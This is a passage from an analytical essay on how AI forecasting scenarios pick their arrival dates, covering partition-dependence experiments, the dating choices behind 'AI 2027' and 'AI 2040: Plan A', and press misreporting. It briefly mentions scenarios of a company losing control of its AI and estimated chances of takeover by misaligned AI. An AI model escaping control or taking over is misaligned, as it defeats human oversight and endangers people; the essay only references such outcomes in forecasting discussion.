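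The same chapter describes the best-known experiment on omitted possibilities, which the chapter's three authors published in 1978. They showed students a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason caused. One group saw six named causes, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh category for all other problems. Two more groups each saw only three of the named causes and the "other" category.

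Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of the failures to "other". In one of the shortened versions, that share should have risen to 46.8%, because "other" now had to include the three missing causes, but it only doubled. About a fifth of the missing 39 percentage points went to "other", and the rest went to the causes still on the page. A second study found the same pattern, and people in it who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

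A set of scenarios that omits late arrival dates resembles the shortened diagram. If the missing dates had a 40% probability and readers behaved like the students, they would assign only about eight of those 40 percentage points to "some other date" and spread the other 32 over the dates in the set.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The causes shown in the diagram may come to mind more easily, people may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Readers of AI scenarios might reasonably show the same trust and assume that experts would not leave out a likely date. A writer can correct that assumption by explaining how the dates were chosen, but this would do less to change which dates come to mind.

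Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that the older explanations were not enough. They proposed that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found that estimates leaned towards an even split across whichever possibilities were listed. This is called partition dependence, because the estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up.

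Ding and Feldman (2025) provide the most useful recent evidence in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. They repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, randomly assigning 603 Americans to one of two wordings of the same questions. One group estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, a wording that suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The other group estimated the probability that the hottest day of the next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven.

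The table compares the mean answers with the even split that each wording suggests. The last column shows how much of the difference between the two even splits appeared in people's answers. It would be 0% if people ignored the wording and 100% if they divided the probability equally.

| Event | Even split: yes-or-no wording | Even split: other wording | Mean answer: yes-or-no wording | Mean answer: other wording | Share of the difference |
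|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% | 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 8% |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50% | 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 4% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 47% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 50% | 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% | 31% |

The IBM difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the lacrosse difference was significant on only one of two statistical tests. The other three differences were clear, though all the effects were smaller than in the original studies.

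These shares allow a rough estimate of how the ten-scenario set might affect a reader who starts out believing that early arrival has a 15% probability. An even split over the ten scenarios would give 40%. If the reader moves between 4% and 47% of the way from 15% to 40%, the estimate rises to somewhere between 16% and 27%. A reader who infers 40% is therefore an extreme case, and the typical error is probably smaller. But nobody in this experiment read a story, and vivid scenarios might add the kind of effect that Carroll found.

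It is less clear that partition dependence changes what people do. Ding and Feldman also offered a hypothetical choice between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM rose more than the other 29 stocks. In the 2003 study, 23% of people took the bet with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the other wording. The repeat found no real difference, with figures of 21% and 24%. This is weaker evidence against an effect on choices than it looks, because the wording had not clearly changed probability estimates for the same stock-market event either. *Partition dependence in consumer choice* also found no effect on adults' choices in three experiments in which 300 participants chose sweets from several bowls, but Ding and Feldman point to another replication of that research that did find an effect.

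Ding and Feldman called their replication mostly successful, though they had to decide part of their criterion for success after seeing the data. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as mixed. Both labels fit, because the effect appeared in three of the four studies and varied a great deal between questions.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

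Planners in the Shell tradition do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. CFG considered likelihoods but made the same choice. It wanted policymakers to understand each possible future and the decisions leading to it, without telling them which was more probable.

CFG still took likelihood into account when it chose its scenarios. It started with nine yes-or-no uncertainties, which combine in 512 ways, and discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It then limited the set to ten scenarios. But it also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG said it did this "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy.

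That was a choice based on importance, much like writing extra early scenarios. In CFG's branches, powerful open-weight models always come with large-scale misuse. CFG never claimed that the two always go together, and says otherwise when describing its methods, but someone who reads only the scenarios couldn't know that.

Convergence Analysis presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, partly because forecasts about AI have been poor. It cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated for months and still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI. In a survey of AI researchers, answers changed a lot with the wording of the question, which suggests that partition dependence and similar effects could distort the probabilities assigned to a set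 of scenarios before any reader sees them.

But Convergence Analysis also accepts that few strategies will work in every scenario. When a strategy works in some and fails in others, somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. If the writers don't do this, readers will have to, and the experiments suggest that the number of branches will influence their judgement.

Even a very rough judgement of probability can be useful. In the example with two policies, B beats A whenever the probability of early arrival is below one-third, so a reader can choose B knowing only that the probability is somewhere around 15% or 20% rather than 40%. Forecasts are too poor to justify printing a figure like "14.7%", but a rough estimate is still worth printing.

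Another objection is that a detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written. Writers would therefore have to assign the probability to the range of years that the branch represents. They would also have to state that range, which is useful in any case.

The hardest objection is that some outcomes depend on what readers do. If a scenario shows governments agreeing to delay AI until 2040, its probability depends partly on how many officials it persuades. A writer can avoid some of this difficulty by giving arrival dates that assume nobody deliberately slows development, as the AI Futures Project does, and estimating the chance of a slowdown separately. This keeps the forecast separate from the proposal, but readers then have to combine the two estimates themselves.

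### Different readers need different scenarios

The chance that a scenario changes a decision depends on what its readers already believe. If Ord is right that governments prepare too little for early arrival and specialists perhaps too much, the same early scenario could be very useful to an official but nearly useless to a safety researcher.

Suppose again that AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of arriving late, and that changing a decision is worth three times as much if AI arrives early. This table uses invented chances of changing a decision.

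| Reader | Chance that an early scenario changes a decision | Chance that a late one does | Value of early, per 100 readers | Value of late, per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 8% | 4% | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Specialist, if Ord is right | 1% | 5% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Specialist, if they also under-prepare | 5% | 5% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The early scenario is worth four times as much as the late one to officials, but less than half as much to specialists. The two groups agree on the forecast and the leverage ratio, so the difference comes only from what each has already taken into account.

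The last row reflects the view of the reader of Ord's essay who thought that specialists, too, were hedging badly. This reader thought that research on problems other than alignment was missing, and that there was too much work on alignment and too little on delaying AI, even though the chance of solving alignment falls when there is less time. If AI came soon, the reader thought the best answer to the other problems was a pause.

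Ord and this reader may both be partly right, because a field can spend most of its effort on early arrival and still neglect some of what early arrival would require. A specialist who has read many stories about a company losing control of its AI in 2028 might learn little from one more. But another scenario with early arrival could still change that specialist's plans if it showed how a pause would begin, or how a government would handle mass unemployment with a year's notice.

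The gain from a changed decision also depends on how long the reader needs to act. A legislator whose law would take two years to pass might be better served by a scenario set in the early 2030s, or by one with an earlier arrival date that focuses on powers the government already has.

Knowledge of the subject only partly protects readers from misreading a set of scenarios. When the same researchers repeated the car experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found a larger benefit from knowledge. Better-informed people were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully. Fox and Clemen likewise found that the bias decreased with knowledge of the subject, but that top experts in decision analysis were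 still susceptible to it. A writer therefore can't assume that specialists will make the correction unprompted.

Members of the public may have the greatest need to be told how likely a scenario is, because many will not have a forecast of their own. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading scientists warned of remote risks from recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The public first praised them, but the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people lost sight of how hypothetical the dangers were. The scientists soon regretted raising the subject.

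### Printing the probabilities and the reasons

The simplest remedy is to print a probability beside each branch, with the threshold and range of years it refers to, and another for all the dates that the set of scenarios leaves out. Labeling those dates "other" without giving a number is not enough, because the students in the car experiment had an "other" category and underused it.

Readers may not fully absorb the probabilities they are given. In their question about a job applicant, Ding and Feldman told every participant that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, yet the question's wording still moved the mean answer by 12 points. The 10% offer rate was only a starting point for judging this applicant, who had a letter of recommendation. A direct statement that "this branch has a 15% probability" might work better, but they did not test one.

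Asking readers to think in ranges is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. In the two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on how the question divided the possibilities.

A writer can also group the scenarios so that readers who judge probability by counting them are misled less. In the ten-scenario example, the writer could present the four early scenarios as variants of one branch, alongside six later branches. A reader who splits the probability evenly among the seven branches would give each about 14.3%, close to the correct figures of 15% for the early branch and 14.2% for each of the others. The early branch can still be four times as long as each of the others. This works only if readers treat the variants as a single branch, so the headings and summary have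 to make the grouping obvious.

Numbers alone may also encourage readers to dismiss an unlikely branch. Ord compares an official who does this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano who hears that it has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The reason for including each date should therefore appear next to its probability. For an early branch, a writer might put:

"We think there is about a 15% chance that AI will reach this level before 2029. We set four of our ten scenarios in those years because an arrival that early would leave little time to prepare, not because we expect it."

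Such a note belongs at the start of the branch. CFG explained its omission, but in a long account of its methods that many readers of the scenarios will never open.

Even this may be too much for people who are not used to probabilities. One reader asked Ord how to explain a wide range of dates to friends who don't think in distributions. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Somebody else proposed giving the three years by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely, much as American universities publish the range of their admitted students' test scores. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. Ord's sentence leaves out the later dates, but it gives an early possibility and a more likely range without a graph. It is also short enough to fit on the cover of a scenario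 set.

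## How published scenarios chose their dates and how readers took them

Two groups have publicly explained how they chose the dates for three scenario projects, though often in a blog post, podcast or online argument rather than alongside the scenario. Their reasons include likelihood, danger and the effort of rewriting a nearly finished draft.

### A ten-year window

In April 2024, Convergence Analysis set out a research programme to explore AI scenarios and test strategies against them. It made short timelines a key focus, meaning transformative AI within about ten years, or by 2034. Its main reason was that it expected these scenarios to be among the most dangerous, because society would have little time to prepare and adapt. It also cited forecasts of early arrival from some leading experts and prediction markets.

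The experts and markets showed only that early arrival was a serious possibility. Convergence gave no probability for it and did not argue that it was more likely than later arrival. So Convergence chose its focus based on the stakes and required only that early arrival be likely enough to take seriously.

Danger, however, adds leverage only while people can still change the outcome. The shortage of time that makes early arrival dangerous also leaves less time to carry out whatever strategies the programme recommends. Convergence did not weigh these two effects against each other.

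This may not matter much for a window as long as ten years. Ord's forecast puts roughly a third of the probability before the spring of 2034, so the window would deserve half the attention if leverage were about twice as high inside it as afterwards. The window would deserve more than half on Greenblatt's forecast for full automation of AI R&D, even if leverage were no higher inside it.

Convergence's choice of which early scenarios to emphasize is more questionable. It planned to study both "threat models", which end in catastrophe, and "theories of victory", which avoid it, but it promised special attention to short timelines only for the threat models. Readers might then see many ways for early arrival to go wrong and few for it to go right, and conclude that it is hopeless.

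Convergence also listed ways its work could backfire, such as attracting investment to advanced AI or intensifying competition. It did not list a loss of credibility if AI came late, and it had little reason to, since the ten-year window does not close until 2034.

### Why *AI 2027* kept its year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a single year in its title, which makes it much easier to check. It describes in detail how AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. Early in 2027 they become good enough at coding to greatly speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The authors wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy and that they were not recommending anything they described. By that standard, leverage should not have affected the date.

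The year came from Kokotajlo's forecast, although Lifland wrote the first draft. The table shows their median dates for artificial general intelligence, as later collected in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft under way | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
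| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

During the drafting, Lifland's median moved seven years earlier and Kokotajlo's moved one year later, but the story stayed in 2027, which was still Kokotajlo's most likely year at publication. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, wrote at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had kept the year for that reason and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that there was about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast.

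Lifland told a critic that the scenario was ultimately supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. He said that the draft was nearly final by the time Kokotajlo changed his mind, that moving it to 2028 would have been a lot of work, and that the other authors found 2027 plausible enough to go along with it.

In *50*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he again said that moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, though the team could adjust its estimates of computing power without changing much else. This is plausible given how the team wrote the story. They finished one period before starting the next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.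 In the story, a theft of model weights in early 2027 affects how close China is that summer, which affects whether an American company dares to slow down in the autumn.

Leverage played a small part at most in the choice of year. Lifland thinks he gave some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but he isn't sure this changed his decision. He said the authors did not explicitly consider how well the year would spread as an idea.

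The authors chose the year because they thought it most likely, and they kept it for convenience. But choosing the most likely year had much the same effect as choosing a year for its leverage. In a right-skewed forecast, the most likely year comes before the median. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast it fell at about the 27th percentile, close to the 30th or so that Delaney recommended planning for because of leverage.

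### The case for a later year

The critic Lifland was answering still found the choice odd. With medians of 2028 and 2031, the authors could have picked 2029 or 2030 and lost little of the shock, because even 2030 would sound like science fiction to most people. If 2027 passed without superintelligence, many people would decide the authors had been wrong all along and miss the point of the story. A later year would also have kept the scenario relevant for longer.

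Lifland replied that the mode was a fair choice as long as it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. He conceded that pushing for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's would probably have been reasonable. The midpoint between their medians is 2029 or 2030, the date the critic wanted.

Another participant defended the early year by comparing the scenario to a project plan. Someone might expect a project to take six months but write a step-by-step plan that takes four. The six-month estimate includes two months for delays that are likely as a group but hard to name individually. The critic answered that a plan without delays shows what happens if everything goes faster than expected.

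Lifland described a similar problem on the podcast. If there is a 3% chance every month of some very strange event, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out every time, even though the chance of at least one such event between April 2025 and the end of 2027 is about 63%. Setbacks get left out in the same way, because no single one is likely enough to include, so a step-by-step story tends to finish early. He thought the team should perhaps have included more surprises.

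This explains why careful authors end up with an early date, but it doesn't make that date the best one to publish. The strongest defence of 2027 came from the participant who had made the comparison with a project plan. Some people think a leader in the field should be conservative in public, while others think they should warn about serious risks that could arrive much sooner than people expect, even if the chance is below 50%. This argument from leverage would have been a good reason to choose 2027, but there is little sign that it was the authors' main reason.

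### Two dates in *AI 2040*

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project explained at the launch that without this intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 because companies would have automated AI R&D that year.

The AI Futures Project says on the scenario's website that it fixed dates because a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. It wants governments to adopt something like the plan soon, because it doesn't know how much time remains. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business executives, relays a fuller explanation from the site. When the work began, Thomas Larsen, who started the project and had the final say, gave roughly even odds of AI R&D being automated by 2030. Kokotajlo had given similar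 odds for 2027 when he and Lifland began the earlier scenario. The group used Larsen's year this time because it hoped to spread its scenarios across the range of dates it considered plausible.

This is again a probability argument, and a better one than for *AI 2027*, because it treats the two scenarios as a set. But the set covers only three years of uncertainty about arrival. Without a deal, AI R&D becomes fully automated in 2027 in one scenario and in 2030 in the other. Someone who sees only the titles might think that they cover 13 years. In January 2026, Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence was 2035, and Kokotajlo gave more than a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Neither scenario shows what happens if AI simply takes longer.

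The later default year also made it easier for the group to tell the story it wanted. For *AI 2027*, the group had tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment during a pause of two or three months. It couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because the political assumptions were too hard to make. Moving the default to 2030 leaves time for an election in 2028 and a treaty in 2029. The group doesn't give this as a reason for choosing 2030, but its plan would be hard to fit into the earlier calendar.

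Even that may not be enough time. One commenter on the launch post doubted that American politicians would adopt the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028, since most of them treat AI and China as separate issues. The commenter also asked why a government worried enough to negotiate a treaty would not take over the AI companies instead. A plan that depends on persuading leaders by a certain year can fail because they take longer to persuade, even if the technology forecast is exactly right.

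The year 2040 came from an estimate of how long a delay could safely last. Alexander, who did some of the writing but is not a listed author, gives his own view of the limits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

- Agreements decay. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Each country might hide about 1.5% of its AI chips. The group calculated that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.
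- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Eventually a university could train a dangerous system on its own hardware, and inspectors could no longer find every machine capable of it.

All three limits allow a delay of at least a decade, but not an indefinite one. The group guesses that people might be able to trust fully aligned AI by around 2040, and in the scenario an intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards. Alexander admits that this last step is there "just for narrative flow". Trusted AI systems would by then be guarding against war and cheating, so he would let them take until 2100 if they needed that long to make superintelligence safe.

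The authors chose to depict Plan A for its leverage rather than its likelihood. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of something like Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, and the chance of a near-full-speed race at 25% to 50%. Lifland estimated a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A, compared with 25% in the race. If publishing the scenario moved one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A, the risk of takeover would fall by about half a point. Lifland was not at all confident in the precise figures, and the group was estimating the benefits of its own proposal. Still, this is the clearest use of leverage in the three cases. The authors used it to choose which response to depict, and took the default arrival date from Larsen's forecast.

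That forecast was out of date within four months of publication, when Lifland and colleagues predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, two years before the treaty in their scenario.

### What the newspapers reported

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read *AI 2027*, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance was one of them. Many more people heard about it from the press.

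In December 2025, the authors released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported on the change in the authors' views. The following month, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in articles by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Some articles had implied that the authors were confident AI would reach a milestone in 2027. Some compared the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one. Some also attributed a forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

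Confusing the mode with the median made a real change look bigger. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measured from his mode of 2027, the move looks like three and a half years. The error would be larger for a forecaster with a longer tail, whose mode and median would be further apart.

*Inc* said in a headline that an expert had predicted AI would "End Humanity in 2027". In *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the headline, AI kills nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030. Its authors wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too sure of the outcome. They didn't vary the date in the same way, and both endings branch from the same events in 2027.

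Caveats did not prevent the confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues had stressed their uncertainty several times in the original text. In November 2025, before these articles appeared, they added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The Irish Examiner reprinted the *Guardian* article under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, even though the article mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected AI later.

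The journalists were not entirely to blame. The authors admitted that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and that their website showed Lifland's forecast by default. They have since changed the default to Kokotajlo's. Lifland's own standard was that using the mode is fine if the authors are open about it. They met that standard only partly, because they disclosed the medians but not where a busy reader would easily find them.

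The story of a delay also quickly became outdated. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier again, mainly because AI was improving at coding faster than they had expected.

### If the year passes quietly

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord warned that when someone names a year and it passes without incident, people may dismiss both that person and the wider community. He expected some of this to happen in 2027, because so many people had heard of the scenario and so many media outlets had presented it as a precise prediction. Ord himself saw it instead as an important illustration of how early arrival might go.

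A writer who names an early year gains influence if AI comes early, but if it comes late, much of the harm would fall on people who didn't choose the date. A researcher who never named a year, or who expected AI in 2040, may find in 2028 that officials no longer return calls. This loss of influence would also come at the worst time for anyone working on later arrival. Ord's list of changes to expect by 2035 includes the possibility that people trying to prevent AI catastrophes will have lost much of their power because their ideas seem discredited.

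One harsher critic said the title gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, to the detriment of more cooperative people. Another asked whether the authors had believed in such a short timeline or had wanted to frighten people with a date near enough to feel real, which might exhaust readers and amount to crying wolf. One author replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short.

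So far, AI 2027 has been more accurate than the critics who called it science fiction expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, while the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same calculation would mean roughly mid-2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and there were several reasonable ways to average the results.

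In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. They titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Todd had earlier found that people would have forecast pretty well by taking what AI company leaders said would happen in six months and allowing six to 18 months for it.

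In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so a 2027 without superintelligence would have fitted his forecast, regardless of what newspapers said. As of the November forecast, the whole group expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. If the year passes without one and without a slowdown, people will have a fair reason to trust the group less.

The public may well see nothing decisive even if the group is right. A company could replace its researchers with AI while most people's lives stayed much the same. The group is also far from sure that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. A successful pause would make 2027 quieter too, and its advocates would struggle to prove what it had prevented.

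Several people already think the revision went too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings, grew uneasy about how forecasters used them. Faster progress at Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research. It is much weaker evidence that an automated researcher would soon master every other field, where the necessary data may be slow to collect. People who expect AI to arrive late usually doubt that step, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds. The distinction also matters for judging the scenario, because the group could be right about AI research in 2027 but wrong about superintelligence.

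Mowshowitz, whose own estimate for 2027 was slightly lower than the group's, thought many of the people revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier. He also thought it was clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 only a negligible chance.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher known for expecting AI late. Kokotajlo gave better than even odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan. Under the break-even test, however, giving those years half the attention requires no extra leverage at Kokotajlo's probability, but four times as much leverage at Erdil's.

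Even Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any computer game sold on Steam and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Someone who remembers only that superintelligence was forecast for 2027 might see these advances and still conclude that the forecasters had been wrong.
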